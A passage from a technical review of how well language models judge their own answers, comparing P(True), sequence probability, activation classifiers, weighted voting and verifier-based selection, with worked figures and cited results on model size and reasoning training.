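| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | Normalized by length | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
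| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three of the incorrect answers and ties it with "BMW Group" for first place. It ranks "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". P(True) therefore orders five of the eight pairs correctly (62.5%, or 69% with half credit for the tie). The sequence probability orders three pairs correctly, its normalized version orders two, and the classifier orders all eight.

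Gemma was very unlikely to write "Volvo Buses", so the researchers had to add it to the list. But when the prompt proposed this answer, its P(True) was as high as that of any other. The model recognized the answer much more easily than it produced it. "Volvo" was the only correct answer Gemma produced, and its P(True) was higher than the incorrect answer's in only two of four pairs.

In this example, P(True) is low for the far-fetched answers but barely separates the plausible ones, and four of the six answers score above 0.9. The classifier perfectly separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones, but its scores would be misleading as probabilities. All six are below 0.5, so a system that accepted only answers above 0.5 would reject both correct ones.

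### Hidden knowledge or a skill learned from labels

Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 questions with answers labeled correct or incorrect, while P(True) came from a prompt without any examples. The classifier's better ranking could therefore mean that the model has knowledge that P(True) doesn't capture, or that the classifier learned from the labels how to spot correct answers.

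Any information the linear classifier uses about the Volvo B58 bus must come from the model's activations, because the labels cannot have taught it the facts. The researchers removed training questions that overlapped with the test, and labels for questions about other products don't reveal who makes the B58. Halving the training set to 1,000 questions made little difference.

But a classifier trained on the labels may learn to use patterns in the activations that have little to do with knowledge. In the Volvo example, both correct answers contain a word from the question and none of the incorrect ones do. A rule that favored such answers would also rank all eight pairs correctly. The researchers excluded questions that contained the whole reference answer, but this question passed the filter because it contains only part of "Volvo Buses".

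The classifier might also have learned to recognize likely answers, because each correct training answer was the model's most likely one, while each incorrect answer was sampled at a temperature of 2, which often produces unlikely text. But this can't be the main explanation for how well it ranked the test answers, because sequence probability measures likelihood directly and ranked them much less accurately.

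The choice of training examples seems to matter a great deal. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a similar classifier on the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. On factual questions from the same collection as the hidden-knowledge study, the classifier for Qwen was well calibrated and had a pooled AUROC of 0.913. Across the paper's factual tests, however, its within-question AUROC was only 0.650, and that of the Ministral classifier was 0.637. Counting how often each answer appeared among the samples worked just as well.

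Xi and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary sampled answers to 10,000 trivia questions, so it could do well by recognizing which questions the model usually gets right. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions the model could answer and used one correct and one incorrect answer to each. Their classifier couldn't rely on question difficulty and had to learn what distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The training examples may not fully explain the difference in results, because one study read the activations before the answer and the other read them after it.

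Other experiments suggest that activations sometimes add little to the information in output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" every time. Yet the difference between its logits for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A classifier trained on its activations reached 0.964. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the logit difference reached 0.980 and the classifier 0.989.

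That logit difference ranks answers in the same order as P(True) normalized over the two verdicts, since one always rises with the other. So in this task, most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already available in the output probabilities. However, these figures are pooled, and the premises were in the prompt. Judging whether a conclusion follows from a text may be quite different from recalling a fact, such as who makes a bus.

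Villuri and colleagues also tested how much a classifier can learn without solving the task. When they removed the premises, a classifier trained on the same model's activations still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible each conclusion sounded by itself. A similar test on the hidden-knowledge questions would give the classifier each answer without its question. If it still ranked the answers well, it would be relying on something other than knowledge of the fact.

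When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did. The incorrect conclusions were often fragments. Names of people and companies contain fewer clues of that kind, so this result is a weaker objection to the hidden-knowledge study.

On simple true or false statements, P(True) can match a trained classifier. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B, and all three had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Typos, unusual word order and translation lowered all three scores, and P(True)'s score fell more steeply as the wording became less familiar to the model. But the researchers retrained the classifiers on each altered version of the statements, while P(True) had only six examples in its prompt, so some of the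 classifiers' apparent robustness may come from the extra training.

A fair comparison would train the model's own true/false verdict on the same labeled answers as the classifier, then test how well each ranks answers to the same question. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, training greatly raised the pooled AUROC of two small models' verdicts. If training also closed the gap between the verdict and the classifier within questions, the classifier's advantage would come from its labels. A remaining gap would be stronger evidence that the activations contain knowledge the verdict does not use.

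## Whether the scores pick out the correct answer

A developer can use P(True) in three ways, and each one needs something different from the score.

| Use | What the system does | What the score has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Gives an answer only if its score is high enough | Separate right answers from wrong ones across questions |
| Selection | Draws several samples for a question and gives the one with the highest score | Put a correct sample in first place |
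| Weighted voting | Adds up the scores of samples that give the same answer, and picks the answer with the highest total | Give correct samples more weight on average |

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues randomly sampled an answer to each question and found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more often correct than answers overall. This result is about abstention, because the cut-off excluded questions rather than selecting a better answer to any of them.

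Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. If 50 answers pass the cut-off and 45 of those are correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but the number of correct answers falls from 50 to 45. Selecting between two samples for each question can raise that number above 50, because the second sample may be right where the first was wrong. For this to happen, the score has to be higher for the second sample in those cases. Scores that only separate easy questions from hard ones, as in the earlier thought experiment, can't distinguish between two samples for the same question.

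### Choosing between two samples

The simplest case is choosing between two samples. Let *p* be the probability that a sample is correct. Let *r* be the probability that the correct sample has the higher score when exactly one of the two is correct, with ties counting as half.

```
both correct       p²            the choice is right
one correct        2p(1 − p)     the choice is right with probability r
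neither correct    (1 − p)²      the choice is wrong

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)r
gain     = accuracy − p = 2p(1 − p)(r − 0.5)
```

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured an average *r* of 0.623 for P(True). If *p* is 0.5, choosing the higher-scoring of two samples raises accuracy from 50% to about 56% (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.623). A perfect score would raise it only to 75%, because both samples are wrong a quarter of the time. The gain is smaller for questions that are easier or harder than this.

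| Accuracy of one sample | Gain with r = 0.623 | Gain with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 9 points |
| 30% | 5.2 points | 21 points |
| 50% | 6.2 points | 25 points |
| 70% | 5.2 points | 21 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 9 points |

The calculation assumes that the two samples are independent and that every question is equally hard. The gain depends heavily on the second assumption. If a model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the other half, a single sample is right 50% of the time overall. But exactly one of two samples is correct on 9.5% of questions, instead of 50%, and the gain shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.2. The value of *r* may differ between questions, as long as the average counts every correct–incorrect pair equally, as Taubenfeld and colleagues do.

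### Why a good average ranking is not enough

With more than two samples, a score selects the correct answer only if it ranks that answer above all the incorrect ones. For example, a question might have one correct sample and nine incorrect ones. A hypothetical score that always ranks the correct sample second, behind the same incorrect one, orders eight of the nine correct-incorrect pairs correctly (89%) but never selects the correct answer. A second hypothetical score that ranks the correct sample first 62% of the time and last otherwise orders only 62% of the pairs correctly, but it selects the correct answer 62% of the time.

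Rare but extreme scoring errors also reduce accuracy more as the number of samples grows. Suppose half of a model's samples are correct, and a score ranks them perfectly except that 2% of the incorrect samples score higher than any correct one. When a correct sample is compared with an incorrect one, the correct sample scores higher 98% of the time, regardless of how many samples are drawn. With two samples, picking the one with the highest score gives a correct answer 74% of the time. With 100 samples, about 50 are incorrect, and the chance that none of these has an extreme score is only about 37%, which is lower than the 50% chance of getting a correct answer by picking a sample at random.

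Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, is less vulnerable to this because one extreme score doesn't affect the count. It can't help with only two samples, though, because they either agree or tie.

### Giving some votes more weight

Taubenfeld and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency, gives each sample a vote whose weight depends on its score:

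```
weight of sample i = exp(score_i / T) / sum of exp(score_j / T) over all samples
total for an answer = sum of the weights of the samples that give it
```

The temperature *T* controls how much the scores count relative to the number of votes. At a very high temperature, every sample has the same weight, which is ordinary majority voting. At a temperature near zero, the top-scoring sample has all the weight, which is selection. For example, if three samples give the answer 12, with scores of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, and two give the answer 15, with scores of 0.93 and 0.95, majority voting picks 12 and selection picks 15.

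| Temperature | Share for 12 | Share for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 86% |
| Near zero | 0% | 100% |

A model's P(True) scores for different samples tend to be similar, so they change the result only if the temperature is low. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned the temperature for each model and type of score on a tenth of the questions, and this tuning requires known answers. Scoring takes little compute, since the model reads about 20 extra tokens after each response and produces one.

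The table shows the averages for nine models and four datasets when the weighted vote uses ten samples. The second column gives the number of samples that majority voting needed for the same accuracy.

| Score used as weight | Samples for an equal majority vote | Samples saved | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 18.6 | 46% | 1.1% |
| Sequence probability, normalized by length | 14.6 | 31% | 0.8% |
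| Verbal confidence, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Verbal confidence, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 10% | 0.2% |

The order is the same as for ranking answers within a question. P(True) saved only 32% of samples when its scores were used directly as weights, without the exponential or the tuned temperature.

The 46% saving and the 1.1% accuracy gain describe the same difference, although the first sounds far more impressive. Accuracy levels off as votes accumulate, so a majority vote needs many more samples for a small gain. A relative gain of 1.1% would raise a model's accuracy from 70.0% to 70.8%. Weighted voting with P(True) is therefore more useful for reducing computation than for improving accuracy.

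Weighted voting helped even less in tests on newer models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven kinds of weighted vote with majority voting on eight models and five benchmarks, using eight samples per problem. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat the majority vote. The weighted and majority votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

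These findings conflict less than they seem to. Althoubi's benchmarks had between 83 and 500 problems each, too few to detect an improvement of less than a point, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues had about 17,000 questions. The two studies also used different weights. Althoubi took one signal from each of six families, including response length, token entropy and hedging words, and fitted a seventh weight to all six. P(True) may not have been one of the six signals.

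Althoubi also shows why a weighted vote can improve little on a majority vote when models reason. The study ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the parameters the same. On average, fewer than half the samples were correct on 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. On the other problems, a majority vote is almost always right already. But reasoning also made two wrong samples more likely to give the same answer. For the larger model, the probability that two wrong samples agreed rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of competition problems. A repeated mistake is harder to outvote, so the scores would have to favor the correct answer more strongly.

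### Models choosing among their own answers

A model can also compare its samples side by side and pick the best one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and open-ended instructions. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the accuracy of the model's choice with that of an answer picked at random from the same list. These are the results for five of the models on the three tasks with right and wrong answers.

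| Model | Mathematics: random → chosen | Trivia: random → chosen | Misconceptions: random → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2% → 8.6% | 37.1% → 20.2% | 30.5% → 25.8% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5% → 36.6% | 47.8% → 46.2% | 48.6% → 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 92.2% → 92.8% | 64.2% → 65.3% | 56.2% → 55.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3% → 76.4% | 67.1% → 69.2% | 65.7% → 66.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6% → 94.3% | 79.9% → 80.1% | 77.4% → 79.1% |

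Only two comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, both on trivia. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1 points and LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2. Across the 14 models, choosing among their own answers lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points in mathematics and 1.0 in trivia, and made almost no difference on misconceptions. Adding more worked examples and written explanations to the prompt didn't change these results much for the LLaMA-2 chat models.

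Two non-autoregressive models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, were exceptions, gaining 4 to 6 points on trivia and misconceptions. Their pretraining included filling in missing passages. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ordinary next-word training may favor writing answers over judging them, but the Flan models also had different training data.

The models chose well when the wrong answers were easy to reject. Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided the wrong mathematical results by 100. The chosen answers then improved for all the models tested in mathematics, and beat the random ones by a wide margin in trivia. So the difficulty came largely from how plausible a model's own mistakes are to it, as the 2022 experiments with different authors also suggested.

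This study is weaker evidence against P(True) than against self-selection in general. The models wrote the number of their preferred answer, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring each answer separately and report little difference. But a gain near zero may occur because the model ranks its samples badly, or because the samples for each question are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. GPT-4-turbo was already 93.6% accurate in mathematics, so it had little room to improve there.

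In September 2026, Kapikiran and colleagues reported somewhat better results with token probabilities and four candidates per question. The table shows accuracy averaged over their five models. The first row is for greedy answers, which a model writes by taking the most likely token at each step.

| How the system chooses | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no selection | 54.1% | 47.4% | 30.5% |
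| Highest sequence probability | 55.7% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Highest probability of "Yes", each answer judged separately | 57.1% | 51.2% | 32.1% |
| Highest probability of its letter in a list | 57.8% | 51.6% | 31.8% |

Judging each answer separately raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points over the greedy answer, but choosing by sequence probability, which requires no judgments, gave about half of that gain. Sequence probability gave a larger share of the gain for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, that model's greedy accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 71.9% when choosing by sequence probability and 72.0% when judging each answer separately.

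That seven-point jump is surprising, since a greedy answer is already a likely one. It suggests that some of the improvement came from how the four candidates differed from the greedy answer rather than from the choice among them. The accuracy of a randomly chosen candidate would settle this, but the study reports neither that nor the accuracy of a majority vote.

Comparing answers in pairs may work better than scoring them one at a time. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each mathematical problem and then chose among them. It either scored each proof from 0 to 7 or compared proofs two at a time, in a knockout tournament or a Swiss tournament, where a loss does not eliminate a proof. The Swiss tournament improved accuracy by 17% on 134 problems, and both tournaments did better than scoring.

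A knockout still needs reliable comparisons. If only one of the eight proofs is correct, it has to win three matches in a row. With a 62.3% chance in each, it would win the tournament 24% of the time, compared with 12.5% if a proof were picked at random. One bad comparison does less harm in a Swiss tournament, which may be why that format suits a judge that is only modestly better than chance.

### No correct sample, or one the score misses

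Selection fails either because none of the samples is correct or because the system picks the wrong one. Researchers separate the two with an oracle, an imaginary judge that always finds a correct sample if there is one:

```
no correct sample        = 1 − oracle accuracy
correct sample missed    = oracle accuracy − accuracy after selection
```

In a study of hidden factual knowledge in three small models, Gekhman and colleagues measured how well the scores pick out the correct answer to questions with short answers. Each model chose among 1,000 sampled answers per question.

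| How the system chooses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Highest sequence probability | 22.3% |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 23.7% |
| Oracle | 44.3% |

The classifier chose a correct answer on 23.7% of questions. On 55.7%, none of the samples was correct, and on the other 20.6%, at least one sample was correct but the classifier chose a wrong one. Better scores could therefore fix at most about a quarter of the failures, and the rest require better samples. Adding the reference answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it raised the classifier's accuracy to 32.0%.

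The classifier's choices beat a random sample by 10.4 points but beat the most common answer by only 1.7. Jiang and colleagues compared their models' choices with random samples, the easier baseline, and still found almost no gain.

Gekhman and colleagues left P(True) out of this comparison, although it had ranked pairs of answers better than sequence probability. A method can rank pairs fairly well and still give a wrong answer the highest score. In their Volvo B58 example, P(True) would have selected "BMW Group" from the answers that Gemma actually produced, while the classifier would have selected "Volvo".

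Drawing more samples raises the oracle's accuracy but doesn't necessarily improve the accuracy of the selected answer. Xi and colleagues used a trained classifier to select among a Qwen model's samples on trivia questions. Going from 16 to 32 samples raised the oracle's accuracy from 86.0% to 87.9%, but the classifier's stayed at 77.8%, just ahead of a majority vote at 77.1%. The classifier trailed the oracle by 2.4 points with two samples and by 10.1 points with 32. On three other factual tests, the classifier did slightly better than the majority vote on one and worse on two.

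An oracle can also overstate what a score could achieve, because it counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will give the right answer at least once in eight samples 90% of the time, but no score based on the model's knowledge could identify which sample is correct.

Whether a better score would help also depends on how many of the samples are correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) covers only questions with both correct and incorrect answers among 32 samples. On school mathematics, choosing by majority vote gave the correct answer 75% of the time, and choosing by the model's own sequence probability did so 63% of the time. When correct samples were in the minority, the vote was right 19% of the time, compared with 22% for a random choice. The vote was nearly perfect when most samples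 were correct, and a specially trained verifier did not improve on it.

On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the same kind of verifier cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%. Countdown may be an unusually favorable case, since anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic.

A poor judge can miss correct answers that a majority vote would have found. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) tested several selectors on the same candidate answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. A majority vote was right on 16.7% of the questions, but a judge model with 32 billion parameters was right on only 6.6%. With a different set of candidates for the same questions, the judge beat the vote, 23.2% to 19.7%. So a selector that works on one set of candidates may not work on another.

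### Selection with frontier models

The best result for a recent frontier system comes from having one model judge another's work. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 300 proofs from research papers in theoretical computer science. A proof-writing system called Colosseum ran once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, producing two proofs of each statement. Gemini 3.7 Flash then wrote eight critiques of Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof. If it judged the proof correct in more than half of them, the system submitted that proof. Otherwise, the system submitted Gemini 3.7 Flash's proof.

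| System | Proofs solved out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 165 | 55.0% |
| Selection between the two | 213 | 71.0% |
| Oracle | 217 | 72.3% |

Each statement had two proofs, and at least one was right for 217 statements. Both were therefore right for 162 + 165 − 217 = 110, and exactly one was right for 107. A random choice would have been right about 164 times. The system was right 213 times, so it chose correctly for 103 of the 107 statements with one right and one wrong proof. That is an *r* of 0.96, compared with 0.62 for P(True) in the earlier study. Of the system's 87 failures, 83 were on statements where neither proof was right, and 4 came from choosing the wrong proof.

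The true figure may be lower because the automated grader that decided which proofs were correct was also a Gemini model. It was given the published proof and agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time, but a wrong proof would count as a success if both the critic and the grader missed the mistake. Changing the number of critiques required for acceptance made little difference. Accuracy never fell below 68.3%, which still corresponds to about 95 correct choices out of 107.

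Paparas and colleagues used a second model because they consider a model a poor judge of its own proofs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a proof it had written, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time. The unanimous verdicts may be correct, but they leave most of the accepted proofs tied, so counting verdicts can't rank them. The token probability behind each verdict might still differ, as might the results of direct comparisons like those that helped o4-mini, but the study tested neither.

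A system with a separate verifier can also improve simply because the verifier is better at answering the question. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this problem in questions about videos and proposes measuring how much better a verifier does when it sees the candidate answers. Of five verifiers, the weakest gained the most from seeing them, but whether a verifier beat a majority vote depended first on how close the vote already was to the oracle. Weak verifiers also tended to favor answers in certain positions in the list. Some gains were real, including 7.9 points over a majority vote on one test when the verifier was a different model. In the proof experiment, the critic's own ability can't explain the whole improvement, because the combined system solved 48 more problems than either model had solved alone.

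## How discrimination varies with model size and training

Larger models answer more questions correctly, but studies disagree on whether they are also better at recognizing which of their answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues compared base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and found that self-evaluation improved with size in almost every case. The accuracy advantage of answers with a P(True) above 0.5 also grew with size. They concluded that the models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

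In September 2026, Kapikiran and colleagues found no such trend among five post-trained models. The table shows each model's accuracy on medical questions, then two AUROCs for each test, one for P(True) on a single answer and one for the best of the study's nine confidence scores.

| Model | Accuracy, MedMCQA | TruthfulQA: P(True) / best | MMLU: P(True) / best | MedMCQA: P(True) / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
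| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31% | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19% | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Ministral 3B | 20% | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.74 |

GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate as Ministral on the medical questions, but Ministral's best AUROC was higher on two of the three tests. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that the most capable model is not necessarily the best at judging its own answers.

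Taking the best of nine scores makes the models look more alike than they are. Six of the fifteen best values come from sequence probability, which involves no self-evaluation. The AUROC of P(True) alone ranges from 0.50 to 0.73, and the range is this wide mainly because GPT-OSS-120B is at chance on every test. That model normally reasons before it answers, and asking for a single-letter verdict may prevent this. Even with that model excluded, the AUROC of P(True) does not rise steadily with size. Small differences are also unreliable. Ministral, for example, got only about 200 of the 1,000 medical questions right, so an AUROC near 0.65 has a margin of error of roughly 0.045.

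Comparisons within one model family give mixed evidence that discrimination improves with size. Phalod found that on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.77 for Qwen-1.5B to 0.89 for Qwen-7B, while the AUROC of length-normalized sequence probability stayed at 0.56. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.55 to 0.67, but rewording the prompt raised the smaller model's score to 0.62, removing more than half of the difference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, about as large as Qwen-7B, scored below 0.5 on both tests.

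### Why the figures are hard to compare

Each model in these studies judges a different set of answers, and a stronger model's remaining mistakes are usually subtler. Suppose wrong answers are either blatant or subtle, and a small and a large model rank a correct answer above each kind with these invented probabilities.

| Judge | Against a blatant mistake | Against a subtle mistake |
|---|---|---|
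| Small model | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Large model | 0.98 | 0.62 |

A large model can be better than a small one at detecting both blatant and subtle mistakes, yet have a lower AUROC on its own answers because fewer of its mistakes are blatant. For example, suppose the large model has an AUROC of 0.98 on blatant mistakes and 0.62 on subtle ones, while the small model has 0.80 and 0.52. If 90% of the small model's mistakes are blatant and only 10% of the large model's are, the small model has an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.77 on its own answers, and the large model has 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.66. If each model judges the other's answers instead, the large model's AUROC is 0.94 and the small model's is 0.55.

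Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests limit the AUROC of weaker models. Althoubi calculates the limit for Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. If the model knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses the rest, then *K* + (1 − *K*) × 0.25 = 0.386, so *K* is 0.181. The other 20.5 percentage points, or 53% of the correct answers, are lucky guesses. A confidence score based on the model's knowledge can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so a lucky guess scores higher than a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.53/2 = 0.735.

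The same calculation gives a limit of 0.83 for Qwen-1.5B on ARC-Challenge and 0.89 for Qwen-7B. Some of the rise that Phalod found could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses rather than better judgment. This is only a rough check, because the software in that study picked the most likely option instead of guessing at random.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave several GPT models 108 forced-choice medical questions each. The larger models did not always discriminate better. GPT-5 had a higher AUROC (0.92) than the smaller GPT-5-nano (0.64), but GPT-4.1-nano (0.87) had a higher AUROC than the larger GPT-4.1-mini (0.79). GPT-5.5 gave no wrong answers, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

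Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used a method from psychology to separate language models' confidence from their ability at the task. For a task with two possible answers, a statistic called d′ measures how well the model tells the two cases apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the ratings reflect all the information that went into the answer.

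One task was to detect whether a sentence was missing a "the". GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508, but the differences in the ratio were too small to be conclusive. Comparing raw confidence ratings could therefore have made GPT-5 seem to have more self-knowledge when it was mostly better at the task. The correction applies to two-choice tasks, not free-text answers, and recent work suggests that the ratio still depends somewhat on ability.

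*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) also tried to separate the two, using token probabilities as the confidence score for four models. More accurate models did not have more informative scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on one set of trivia questions and zero on another. But with only four models, a third of random orderings would give a correlation at least as strong as −0.80 in either direction.

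### What grows with pretraining compute

The idea that checking improves faster than answering has its own measure, the generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it much like verifier gain, as the accuracy a model gains by keeping only the answers it rates highly. The relative gap divides this by the largest gain possible:

```
relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all answers)
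               (for each question, then averaged)
```

In one study, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families generated 128 answers per question. The models then judged these answers in several ways, including the probability they gave to the label "Correct", a measure similar to P(True), and a score from 1 to 10 that they wrote after some reasoning.

On mathematics problems, when the models wrote a score after reasoning, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Song and colleagues conjecture that this gap rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a different slope for each model family. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

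Judging answers by the probability of "Correct" was less stable. Some 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained nothing or lost accuracy. In one comparison of Qwen2 models, the absolute gap with this method was 3.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 5.3 at 1.5 billion, 4.7 at 7 billion and 2.4 at 72 billion.

A growing relative gap does not by itself mean that a model has become a better judge. For example, a hypothetical judge that always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would have different relative gaps on models of different accuracy.

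| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 4% |
| 30% | 56% | 26 points | 38% |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points | 62% |

The relative gap keeps growing and the absolute gap rises and then falls, even though the judge never changes. This also weakens the 2022 argument, which relied on the difference between the accuracy of accepted answers and overall accuracy. The smallest models in that study were almost always wrong on several tasks, so the difference could have grown just because larger models got more answers right. However, if larger models make subtler mistakes, a judge has to improve just to keep accepting only 30% of those mistakes.

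The evidence is clearer when different models judge the same answers. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute when the model writing the answers stayed the same. The gap shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger when the verifier stayed the same. Both results held for Llama-2 and Qwen2 models, with either written scores or the probability of "Correct". In the 2022 cross-evaluation, larger models were also better judges of every model's samples. Larger models therefore seem to be better at judging answers, but as a model grows, its own mistakes also become harder to spot.

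The gap was close to zero on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2's accuracy rose from 14% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion, but filtering always added less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model either learned the fact or did not.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used a different measure and found a gap between recognizing facts and producing them. They trained eight models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognize a correct answer and reject an altered one before they could produce the answer. With more training, production usually caught up. Later training on unrelated facts made production fall sharply, but recognition fell less, especially in larger models.

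These results are compatible, since rejecting an altered fact is easier than rejecting a plausible mistake that the model itself made. They also complicate the idea that checking improves faster than answering as models improve, because models learn to check a given fact before they learn to answer with it. Davidson and colleagues saw the same sequence in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which could recognize but not recall facts that probably appear only rarely in their training data, such as older basketball scores.

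### Training models to reason

Reasoning training makes models more accurate and often better calibrated, but it can make their right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning models with the same architecture and size. The reasoning models' precision was 78% better and their calibration error 61% better, but their AUROC was 23% lower. In a statistical analysis, the higher precision accounted for the better calibration, and reasoning showed no separate effect. Asking the instruction-tuned models to reason step by step had similar but smaller effects.

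*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports a similar pattern for verbal confidence, in which some models became more accurate and more confident, but their confidence separated correct answers from errors less well. Agreement among samples may also separate them less well when reasoning is on. On problems outside the main test set, Althoubi found an AUROC of 0.81 with reasoning on and 0.87 with it off for Qwen3-8B, and 0.83 and 0.89 for the 32-billion-parameter version. But turning reasoning off helped on only three of five benchmarks, and none of those differences was clear on its own.

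A higher AUROC can also overstate how well a non-reasoning model judges its own answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally better at stating their confidence, but a few non-reasoning models had higher AUROCs. Those models mostly said 95% if their result was among the listed options, and 85% if it was not and they had to pick the closest one. They could tell they had made a mistake because their result was missing from the options, which would not happen with an open question.

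The most direct evidence on P(True) comes from Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They measured AUROC within each question, using 64 or 128 samples per question from five reasoning models. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and one test of olympiad-level science.

| Model | Science | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 | Average |
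|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

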